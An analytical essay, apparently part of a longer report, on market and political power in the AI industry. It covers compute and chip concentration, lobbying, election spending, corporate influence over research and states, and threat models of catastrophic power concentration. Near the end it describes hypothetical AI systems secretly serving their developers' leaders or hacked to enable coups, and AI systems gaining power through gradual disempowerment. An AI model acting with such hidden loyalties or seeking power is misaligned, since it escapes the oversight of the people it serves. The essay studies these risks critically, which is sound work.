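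Vertical integration, in which one firm owns several stages of production, has mixed effects. It can lower prices by removing a double markup. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. A single monopolist earns most by charging $50. If it must buy an essential input from another monopolist, the supplier earns most by charging $50 per unit, and the seller then earns most by charging $75. Customers buy 25 units instead of 50. A company that makes its own chips and models could avoid the second markup.

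The danger is foreclosure, where a firm that controls an essential input withholds it from rivals. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, develops frontier models, and rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor. If Google refused to renew Anthropic's contract, it could hurt a rival, but it would also lose a large customer. Marciniak adds that leaving an integrated supplier can be expensive, because the customer has adapted its data, security procedures and staff training to that company's products.

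Partnerships between cloud firms and developers create some of the same dependence without common ownership. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. These deals made the model market less concentrated by helping the two developers reach the frontier without building data centres first. But part of what the developers earn goes to firms that make competing models. SpaceX, for example, develops its own models and rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

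### Competition among developers

Epoch AI's capabilities index combines the results of many tests into one score. By Epoch's count, the lead on the index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. No company could hold first place for long, which suggests that these pressures are not overwhelming, since otherwise one developer should by now be well ahead. But the lead can change many times among the same three or four companies, so the count is poor evidence that newcomers can join them.

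The Arena scores show how small the gaps were. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Arena uses a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a difference of d points gives the stronger side an expected share of the wins equal to:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On Arena, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that the higher-rated model would be expected to win about 53% of comparisons. Even DeepSeek, 79 points behind the leader, would be expected to win 39% of comparisons against it. But Arena voters often ask fairly ordinary questions, and a model that looks only slightly better on those might be far better at a programming task that takes a week.

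Open-weight models also limit what the developers of closed models can charge for anything but their newest models, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines or pay any host that offers it. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag behind the best closed models by about four months. Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

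However, the gap between open and closed models can widen again. On Stanford HAI's measure, the best closed model led the best open one by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026. Open models also depend on companies that spend heavily to build them and then give them away. These companies can't recall weights they have already released, but they can keep their next models closed.

Prices for a fixed level of capability have also fallen, so customers are getting more for their money. Competition between developers could explain this, but so could better chips and more efficient models, because even a monopolist would normally pass on some of the saving if its costs fell. Judging how much market power developers have would require comparing prices with costs, and that comparison depends on how a company spreads its enormous development costs over the years.

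### Many models, few suppliers

AI developers can compete with one another even when the supply of computing power is highly concentrated. If ten developers each had 10% of customers, their market would score 1,000 on the concentration index. If they all rented computing from two cloud companies of equal size, the cloud market would score 5,000, and if both cloud companies bought their chips from one firm, the chip market would score 10,000. Customers could then switch between developers without reducing the chip maker's sales. Marciniak argues that in the real industry, too, models that look like alternatives may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

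Suppliers earlier in the chain can affect everyone after them through price or by withholding supply, and Akimitsu gives a rule for telling which matters. For a small change, the percentage rise in a product's cost equals the percentage rise in an input's price multiplied by that input's share of the cost. If gallium, a metal used in some chips, made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a 10% rise in its price would add only 0.01% to the cost of the chip. But China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States. Without the metal, a chip maker can't make those chips at any price. AI processors make up a large part of a data centre's cost, so Nvidia can affect developers both through its prices and by choosing whom to supply first.

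Nvidia's largest customers also limit its power. Epoch AI reports that the top four or five provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, and customers that large can bargain or design their own chips. Google has designed its own and now also supplies them to other companies' data centres, including through Oracle. This gives AI developers an alternative to Nvidia, but it makes some of them more dependent on Google and does little to reduce the industry's dependence on TSMC.

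The leading developers don't yet use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates the total at around 20 million H100 equivalents, and its median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI at the end of 2025 add up to about 6 million. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers and products such as Google's and Meta's advertising systems. In principle, a new developer could rent what it needs, although the owners may prefer to keep the capacity for themselves or for customers with long contracts.

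An opinion article in Mint predicts that at most two or three firms will succeed, because of scale, scope and network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects consolidation among newcomers to the cloud market and thinks many of them will struggle to make a profit. The article's prediction seems too confident when at least four companies are so close together and the largest cloud firm is losing share. It would become more plausible if investors stopped funding developers that have no older business to support them, or if open-weight models fell years behind instead of months.

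Concentration among suppliers looks more durable, because new chip factories take years to build and ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines. Ownership of the finished chips could change sooner. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and that Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's processors in 2026. Such purchases would make Anthropic less dependent on rented machines and give Google more business as a chip supplier.

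## Corporate power beyond the market

A company's market share helps to show how easily its customers could leave, but not whether the company can change a law, influence what scientists study or decide whether an army has an internet connection. Political scientists treat these abilities as forms of power, though they disagree about how broadly to define it.

### What counts as power

The best-known definition of power comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. *The Machinery of Power* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2021) adopts this definition and distinguishes "power over" someone from "power to" do something. A company that trains a better model gains the power to solve more problems, but it has power over a government only if it can change what the government does, for example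 by threatening to withhold the model. The paper lists four common methods of exercising power over others: making an action difficult or impossible, rewarding or punishing it, giving instructions, and persuading.

The political theorist Steven Lukes thought that power had three dimensions. People can get their way in an open decision, keep a question off the agenda, or shape what others want. Suppose a company opposes mandatory safety tests for AI models. It could lobby to defeat a bill that requires them. It could also be so important to the local economy that nobody dares to draft such a bill, or it could convince voters over the years that the tests are pointless. The last kind of influence is the hardest to prove, because that requires knowing what the voters would otherwise have wanted.

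Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, used the term structural power for the ability to shape the conditions under which others must act, without giving them orders. In *The Retreat of the State*, she argued that markets had become the masters of governments on many crucial issues. Reis (2025) applies this passage to AI companies in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*.

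*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) uses a related division into instrumental, structural and discursive power. Instrumental power is direct influence, such as lobbying. Structural power comes from a firm's position, for instance when a government considers it too big to fail. Discursive power is influence over what people want and regard as normal. One of the paper's examples is Amazon's Ring doorbell camera, which may make it seem normal to watch one's neighbours all day. Srivastava and Bullock point out that researchers can track corporate spending far more easily than influence over preferences, so the best evidence is about instrumental power, even if the other two matter more.

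A firm can have market power without much political power. Nvidia already dominated AI chips in 2024, but it spent just $640,000 on lobbying the federal government that year, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). It couldn't prevent the export controls that kept its best chips out of China.

In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that Meta wasn't a monopolist, because TikTok and YouTube compete with it. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports both this ruling and Meta's launch of two political committees, one of which pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to state candidates who favour AI. A company can therefore pay for a political campaign without having a monopoly, although the ruling doesn't prove that Meta has no market power, and the pledge doesn't show that it has gained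 influence.

### Lobbying

In the third quarter of 2023, Anthropic had only just registered to lobby in Washington and spent at least $50,000, while Meta spent $5.1 million and Amazon $4.3 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a quarterly record for each. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put their combined spending 61% higher than a year earlier. Its total of $7.5 million exceeds the sum of the companies' own figures. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, which also prevent an exact comparison between the companies.

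These sums are records for AI developers but ordinary for large technology companies. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, which relays reporting by The Verge. More than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*.

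PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the companies are trying to stop tougher regulation and to shape the rules on data centres and the testing of advanced models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says they also want the government to support them. Anthropic's filing covered children's online safety, export controls and a bill that would make data-centre developers pay for the electricity costs they cause. OpenAI's included protection from antitrust law when competitors share information.

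None of this shows that the lobbying worked. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a filing doesn't even show whether a company supported or opposed a bill. Money can't be the industry's main advantage, since these amounts are tiny for such companies and many other groups can match them. AARP, an association for older Americans, spent $3.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, more than Google did. AI developers' detailed knowledge of systems that officials often can't examine themselves is scarcer. Officials who depend on that knowledge may be more exposed to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

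### Elections

The industry has put far more money into elections. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate's campaign.

The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It advocates light regulation and a national law that overrides state AI laws.

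A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its affiliate Public First Action has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, complained in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's donations.

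The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on frontier AI, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost despite Public First's larger spending. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. If Leading the Future's spending helped defeat Bores, it removed an opponent but did not produce a Congressman who shared the group's views.

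By November, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in their biggest competitive race, the South Carolina Senate contest. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

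The cryptocurrency industry, which uses similar methods, spent about twice as much. According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of these twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

A super PAC can raise its overall win rate by supporting likely winners, so a high rate doesn't show that its spending changed who was elected. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, claimed 86 winners in 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, finds that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Money spent on likely winners isn't necessarily wasted, because it may earn a politician's goodwill.

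Some of the largest sums came from individuals. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Nearly all of Musk's candidates for statewide office in Texas lost.

The election is therefore poor evidence that AI companies can buy a Congress. It's also weak evidence that their money is useless, because a national swing to the Democrats defeated many Republicans regardless of who paid for their advertisements. A super PAC can influence politicians without winning races. If a legislator drops a bill because she fears an $8 million campaign against her, the company has kept the bill off the agenda and may never have to spend the money. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which favours stricter campaign finance rules, expected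 the spending to pay off in the new Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Legislators would presumably fear such campaigns less now that so many expensive ones have failed, but the new Congress's votes on AI will be a better test of the money's influence than the number of seats won.

### Industry's share of AI research

Companies also influence the science on which AI policy depends. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson studied this influence in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Science, 2023). According to Chesterman's summary of the evidence, industry's models in 2021 had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones, a rough indication of the computing power behind them. The US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence that year, and Google spent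 as much on DeepMind alone. University posts for AI researchers had barely increased since 2006, while those in industry had grown eightfold.

Industry still had a very large lead in AI in 2025, when it produced nearly all the notable models on Stanford's list and five American companies owned most of the world's AI compute. This lead gives companies what Shevlane and Dafoe call power to do something. Companies also gain power over other researchers who need their models or computers.

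Researchers studying a closed model usually have to use the developer's API. The developer can change the model during an experiment, restrict certain uses or close the researchers' account. Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can keep and inspect their own copies, but findings about an open model may not apply to the closed models that the public uses.

Corporate influence over which questions researchers ask is harder to measure. A company has little reason to pay for research that might embarrass it, and if the work requires thousands of chips, a university may be unable to do it alone. If the research goes undone as a result, this would be an example of control over the agenda in Lukes's sense, even if nobody at the company tried to stop it. However, counts of notable models exaggerate industry's control over the field as a whole, because theory, small experiments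 and many kinds of testing need much less compute.

A company's own researchers can limit what it does. In 2018 Google employees pressed the company to leave Project Maven, a US military project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Reis argues that such workers have bargaining power because their skills are scarce and in demand. She also cites signs that companies have more recently taken on military work with less resistance from staff, so this check seems to depend as much on employees' politics as on the scarcity of their skills.

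### When governments depend on a firm

Villani and colleagues feared that buying from foreign firms would lead to foreign control, but they had no clear case of it. There are now at least two cases worth examining.

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became critical to Ukraine's resistance after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. According to Chatham House, a foreign-affairs institute in London, this left it unclear who decided how and where the Ukrainians could use the service. In September 2023 Musk said he had refused an emergency request to switch on coverage as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said the aim was obviously to sink much of the Russian fleet, and that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

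By that account, a private individual decided whether a country at war could use its main communications system for an attack. Musk may have had a good reason, but no Ukrainian voter or court could hold him accountable for the decision. Starlink also helped Ukraine fight by providing communications that it would have struggled to get elsewhere, though the same contract gave SpaceX more power over how Ukraine fought. The American government became more involved as well, and in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine.

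The other case involves the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies from providing services to their target. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

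Microsoft, however, said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the sanctioned official. Khan lost access in both accounts, but they differ on who was responsible. Microsoft's wording would be consistent with the court itself having disconnected him to protect the service for everyone else.

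On either account, a decision in Washington affected an international prosecutor's correspondence because the court used an American supplier. This supports the French worry, although the power belonged mainly to the supplier's home state. In Ukraine, by contrast, Musk described the decision as his own.

The cases also differ in how easily the customer could leave. One official can move his email to another provider quickly, though moving a whole institution's files and software takes much longer. Ukraine had no equally good replacement for thousands of satellite terminals during a war. Governments can prepare substitutes, but they must pay for them while the original service still works.

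### Do the largest firms rival states?

In 2017 Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry. Its foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, explained that companies such as Google and Microsoft had more economic strength and effect on daily life than many of the countries where Denmark had embassies. *Net Reach*, an essay by Segal from around that time, describes such firms as partly independent actors in foreign policy. In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, went further and called the world "technopolar", meaning that technology companies hold some of the power that states used to have.

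People often support such claims by comparing a company's market value with a country's gross domestic product (GDP). Nvidia's value of about $6 trillion in October 2026 exceeded the annual GDP of almost every country. But GDP measures what a country produces in one year, whereas market value is the price of all a company's shares, which depends on the profits that investors expect for as long as the company lasts. In a simple model where profits grow at a constant rate:

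market value = next year's profit / (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the growth rate of profits. With invented figures of $150 billion in profit, a required return of 8% and growth of 5%, the company is worth $5 trillion. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4%, its value falls by a quarter, to $3.75 trillion. A fall of that size in a country's GDP would be a catastrophe, but the company still has the same factories, staff and customers.

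Revenue and GDP are both yearly figures, but they aren't comparable because GDP counts value added, which is the value of what a business sells minus the goods and services it uses up in producing it. A company that sells $100 billion of services and spends $60 billion on electricity, software and other companies' work adds $40 billion to GDP. Comparing its revenue with a country's GDP overstates its size by a factor of two and a half.

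Even a correct comparison between a company and a state would measure only economic size. A government can tax and imprison people without their consent, and it can change the laws under which a company operates. Despite its market value, Nvidia still needs the US government's permission to sell its best chips to China.

The East India Company is a better example of a firm that acted as a state. Its charter of 1661 gave it territory and the right to wage war against non-Christian peoples. According to Chesterman, in the early nineteenth century it controlled half of world trade and had its own army. He accepts that today's technology companies have no comparable economic or military power, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. He may be right, since billions of people use their products every day, but such influence is much easier to resist than an army.

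The East India Company's powers also came from the British state, which took over the company's government of India in 1858. The United Fruit Company may be a closer parallel to modern firms. It had no army that could overthrow Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, so it lobbied the Eisenhower administration to support a coup, which took place in 1954.

Chatham House argues that states still constrain technology firms more than talk of corporate power suggests. Indian authorities often shut down internet access to prevent unrest, and they increasingly influence what social networks censor. American export controls affect where companies build factories and develop advanced chips. In some countries, the firm and the state aren't really separate. Segal adds that LinkedIn left Russia because it wouldn't store Russian users' data there, and that Apple removed anti-censorship tools from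 its Chinese app store to comply with the law. In June 2026, the US government moved to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS.

Most of these examples involve large countries, however. A company that leaves a country of two million people may lose very little compared with one that leaves India or China. Segal expected that firms that dominated AI could come to coerce small states by controlling the supply of essential services. Chatham House also concedes that, with some exceptions, governments get involved too late or have too few qualified staff to deal with companies as equals in fields such as AI. The claim that firms rival states is therefore most plausible for small states and services that few others can provide. It is wrong about the United States and China, which can stop their own companies from selling a product or force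 them to change it.

### Multinationals between states

A multinational gains bargaining power when several countries want the same investment. Suppose two countries compete for a data centre that would earn $500 million a year in taxable profit. If both tax profits at 20%, the winner would collect $100 million. One country could cut its rate to 15% to win the project and still collect $75 million, but the other could then offer 10%. They could keep undercutting each other until the tax barely covers the public cost of the site, even though both would prefer to keep the rate at 20%. Countries can also weaken safety or environmental rules to compete for investment.

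Governments may hold back from regulating even when no company threatens to leave. Chesterman observes that most governments outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. Companies and their allies encourage this fear. When Leading the Future began its campaign against Bores, it argued that state laws like his would help China win the race for AI leadership, an argument that can persuade even voters who don't expect AI companies to move there.

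A company's threat to leave has limits. Once it has spent billions on a data centre and its power connection, the host government can raise taxes without much risk that the company will move. The European Union can also regulate models sold in Europe wherever their developers are, so a threat to leave the European market is credible only if the company would give up its revenue there. Governments that coordinate can avoid undercutting each other, although each still has a reason to break the agreement.

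Farrell and Newman, political scientists whose work Reis uses, show how a home state can use its companies' foreign networks to increase its own power. The United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic because so much of it passed through American territory and companies. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, defended this by calling it a "home game". A home state can also cut foreigners off from its companies, as it does with export controls on chips. The sanctions on Khan had a similar effect on one person.

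This gives the home state a reason to keep its companies large. Reis argues that governments would often rather rely on powerful firms than constrain them, because the firms add to national strength. In that case, a foreign government can't count on Washington to restrain an American company, even when American regulators share its concerns. Srivastava and Bullock likewise expect states and companies to cooperate and compete at the same time.

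In 2013, Edward Snowden's revelations about US government surveillance damaged foreign customers' trust in American technology firms. To win it back, the firms adopted encryption widely and challenged the government in court. Their interests therefore aren't identical to their home state's. A firm that earns much of its revenue abroad has a reason to resist when its government wants to use it against those customers, but it usually has to obey a lawful order in the end.

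## When concentrated power would be a catastrophe

The power of the companies discussed so far can do serious harm, but governments, courts and competitors can still limit it or take it away.

Some researchers fear that AI could lead to a catastrophic concentration of power, in which a small group makes the decisions that matter most to almost everyone. The group would escape every check, including courts, elections, competitors, strikes and foreign armies. Its power would be hard to reverse and might last for generations. Nothing like this exists at a global scale today. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

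The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979 and faced almost no check inside the country until Vietnam invaded and overthrew them. By the definition above, their rule wasn't a catastrophic concentration of power, because an outside army could end it. The definition covers only power that nobody can remove, regardless of how much people suffer under it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" more loosely, for harm that affects about a tenth of humanity but allows recovery. It would class a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, meaning one from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

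### The argument and its premises

The argument that AI could cause such a concentration has four premises:

1. Rulers and owners have always needed many people's cooperation, which has limited what they could do.
2. AI may replace many of those people.
3. A developer that leads in AI may be able to turn its lead into a larger one.
4. Whoever gained control in this way could then entrench it.

The first premise is mainly a claim about the past, and the rest are predictions. If each premise has a 50% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is about 6% (0.5⁴). At 90% each, it is about 66%. Modest disagreements about the premises can therefore lead to very different conclusions, although even 6% would be a high probability for an irreversible outcome. Some versions of the argument need fewer premises.

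### Versions with and without a plot

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the most modest claim, suggesting that relations between states and corporations could be a risk factor. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, because it might push the countries to use nuclear or biological weapons. If technology companies gained more lobbying power, or if politicians were divided over how to regulate them, a government might fail to prepare for a pandemic or some other danger. A race between a state and a company to develop AI could also lead them to neglect safety.

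Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give one example of technology companies putting pressure on a government. When Australia proposed in February 2021 that platforms should pay for the news they distribute, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. They eventually reached an agreement with the government. That dispute was about payments to publishers, however, and nobody has shown that a company's resistance has made a global catastrophe more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present this link as a hypothesis. One advantage of the hypothesis is that it does not depend on AI much more powerful than what existed in 2022.

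Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the possibility that a small group could use AI to seize a government in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People planning a coup have usually had to recruit soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or report them. If AI systems did the work of those soldiers and officials, their obedience would depend on who had trained them and who gave them orders. 80,000 Hours describes military systems that are loyal to a head of state instead of the law, systems that secretly serve the leaders of the company that built them, and systems that an outsider has hacked. The plotters could therefore work in a government, a company or a foreign state.

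No such coup has happened, so the argument that one could happen rests on past coups and expected technology. In several past coups, a few battalions took power by persuading other forces not to intervene, which suggests that plotters might not need to automate a whole army. But coups almost never happen in mature democracies. An automated coup would also require governments to hand over a large part of their armed forces to AI without adequate safeguards, which they can refuse to do.

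Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a catastrophe could happen without anyone plotting it. In their view, economies and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because neither could run without human work. For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour.

Suppose a firm replaces its staff with cheaper AI. Its competitors have to follow or lose customers. Households earn less, so companies respond less to what households want, and the government collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages. The government then has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Companies also use their new wealth to lobby for rules that let them replace more people. Most people end up without influence, even though each manager and minister may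 be acting sensibly.

In the milder outcome, people might be richer than today but have little say in what happens. In the worst one, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think power might pass to the AI systems rather than their owners, so their scenario only partly overlaps with the concentration of power in a few companies. It also doesn't require any developer to pull ahead, so evidence that AI companies are closely matched doesn't count against it.

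People might notice what was happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the conflict, political organisation and resistance that new technologies have often provoked. The American votes against data centres in November 2026 are an example of this kind of resistance.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that pressure in one area weakens resistance in another, as when companies use economic power to influence politics. Resistance seems more likely to work than they allow while people can still withhold their labour and their votes still count. However, a local vote against a data centre may only move it elsewhere, and it doesn't stop employers from using AI. Jedlička also gives reason for concern, since he expects that the mere anticipation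 of very powerful AI could cause a major social upheaval.

### How much the powerful need everyone else

Governments have long depended on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence made states more responsive, since a government that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. They also point to "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income. These governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway has earned large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. Institutions that were strong before the money arrived may survive it, which would give today's democracies a better chance than the comparison with rentier states suggests.

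A large workforce is also a less reliable check on power than its size suggests. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million, and argues that leaders of such undertakings have to convince people that the work is at least acceptable. But most of the Manhattan Project's workers didn't know they were building an atomic bomb. Dependence on others does limit rulers, but it doesn't prevent atrocities. The Khmer Rouge also needed cooperation, and got enough of it to commit mass murder.

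The evidence that AI could replace most of these people consists mainly of forecasts. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it would automate all human occupations only by 2116. The difference between tasks and occupations cannot easily explain a 69-year gap, so neither date deserves much confidence.

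How much human work AI would have to replace depends on the danger. A ruler who wants to crush a revolt needs AI to replace soldiers and police, but not workers such as hairdressers. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to take over a much larger share of ordinary work, because otherwise people would keep their wages and much of their influence.

### A compounding lead

A developer that automates AI research could use its best model to build a better one, then use that model to build the next. If its rivals lacked equally good tools, its lead would grow.

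Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every D months. A developer that is L months ahead then has 2^(L/D) times its rival's capability. If the leader moves m times as fast for the next t months, it makes mt months of progress at the old speed while its rival makes t. The lead grows by (m − 1)t months, so the new ratio is:

ratio = 2^((L + (m − 1)t) / D)

In an invented example, the leader is four months ahead of its rival and capability doubles every four months, so the leader starts with 2^(4/4), or twice, its rival's capability. If the leader then progresses twice as fast as its rival for a year, the ratio becomes 2^((4 + 12)/4), or 16.

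This result depends on how much faster the leader moves and for how long. If the rival obtained the same tools after three months, the ratio would level off at about 3.4. If the leader moved just 10% faster, the ratio after a year would be about 2.5. If both companies doubled their speed at once, the ratio would stay at 2, but the time the rival needed to reach the leader's current level would fall from four months to two.

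The calculation also leaves out several things that would affect a real race. The rival could hire the leader's researchers, copy its methods or rent its published models. The leader might run short of computing power for experiments, or find that improvements become harder once it has made the easy ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this growing difficulty in a mathematical model, along with the delay before a better model makes research more productive. Only part of the potential gain may remain after a new model is designed, tested, trained and deployed.

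How capability is measured also matters. The length of the tasks a model can complete can double, but Epoch AI's capabilities index adds points, so a model with twice the score isn't twice as capable in any useful sense. Even where doubling makes sense, 16 times the capability needn't bring 16 times the money or military strength. A company that can automate a year-long project still needs somebody to buy the result, and perhaps a regulator to approve it.

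### The evidence from AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue that it might not. They ask when AI would reach what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same.

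Their basic model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can train an equally good model with less computing power. By one measure, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. An increase in efficiency affects later research in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it produces more capable AI, which can help with the search. Progress accelerates by itself if:

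a + b × c > 1

Here, a 1% rise in efficiency directly changes the rate of improvement by a%. It also raises AI capability by c%, and each 1% rise in capability raises the rate of improvement by b%. With invented values of a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the sum a + bc is 0.8. Research would continue, but the growth rate would fall unless the company added people or computers. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, so that b was 1, the sum would be 1.2 and progress would speed up.

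In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1, so companies have needed more and more researchers to maintain the same growth rate. AI could be different because it can do some of the research itself. But Cunningham and colleagues' condition can still fail if good ideas become scarce, or if research needs human judgement or experiments that AI can't speed up. So automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee an explosion.

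Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point on Epoch AI's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to sustain an acceleration. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with some independence. On these figures, AI research was not in a self-sustaining acceleration in September 2026.

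A 9% gain per point is still large. Over ten points on the index, it would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about 4 times at the 15% threshold. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

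Other evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that surveys and benchmarks suggest AI is increasingly useful for discovering better algorithms. But algorithmic progress has so far depended on growing computing power, and shortages of electricity or capital could slow that growth. AI might also become very good at the narrow tasks that improve AI without improving as much at running a business or an army. Research could then accelerate while the leading company gained much less power over everyone else. Outsiders don't have the data to settle these questions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the largest gaps include how fast efficiency improves inside the companies and what share of technical advances AI produces.

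Their threshold also doesn't test whether one developer will pull ahead. If every leading company crossed it at the same time, AI could improve extremely fast without any of them gaining a lead. And one company could pull ahead with a gain below 15% if its rivals lacked similar tools.

So far, no developer seems to have turned its lead into a decisive one. The best evidence against the premise that a lead will grow is that the top of Epoch AI's index changes often and open-weight models lag the leading models by only a short time. But this evidence comes from a period when AI research still depended heavily on people, and public rankings omit models that companies use internally but have not released.

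### Physical control and entrenchment

A developer with a large lead would still depend on chips that TSMC manufactures and on power connections that other people control. Its models would run in buildings on some state's territory, where police can enter, and no AI company has an army to keep them out. The US government's move against Anthropic's Fable model suggests that officials are willing to intervene against a leading developer.

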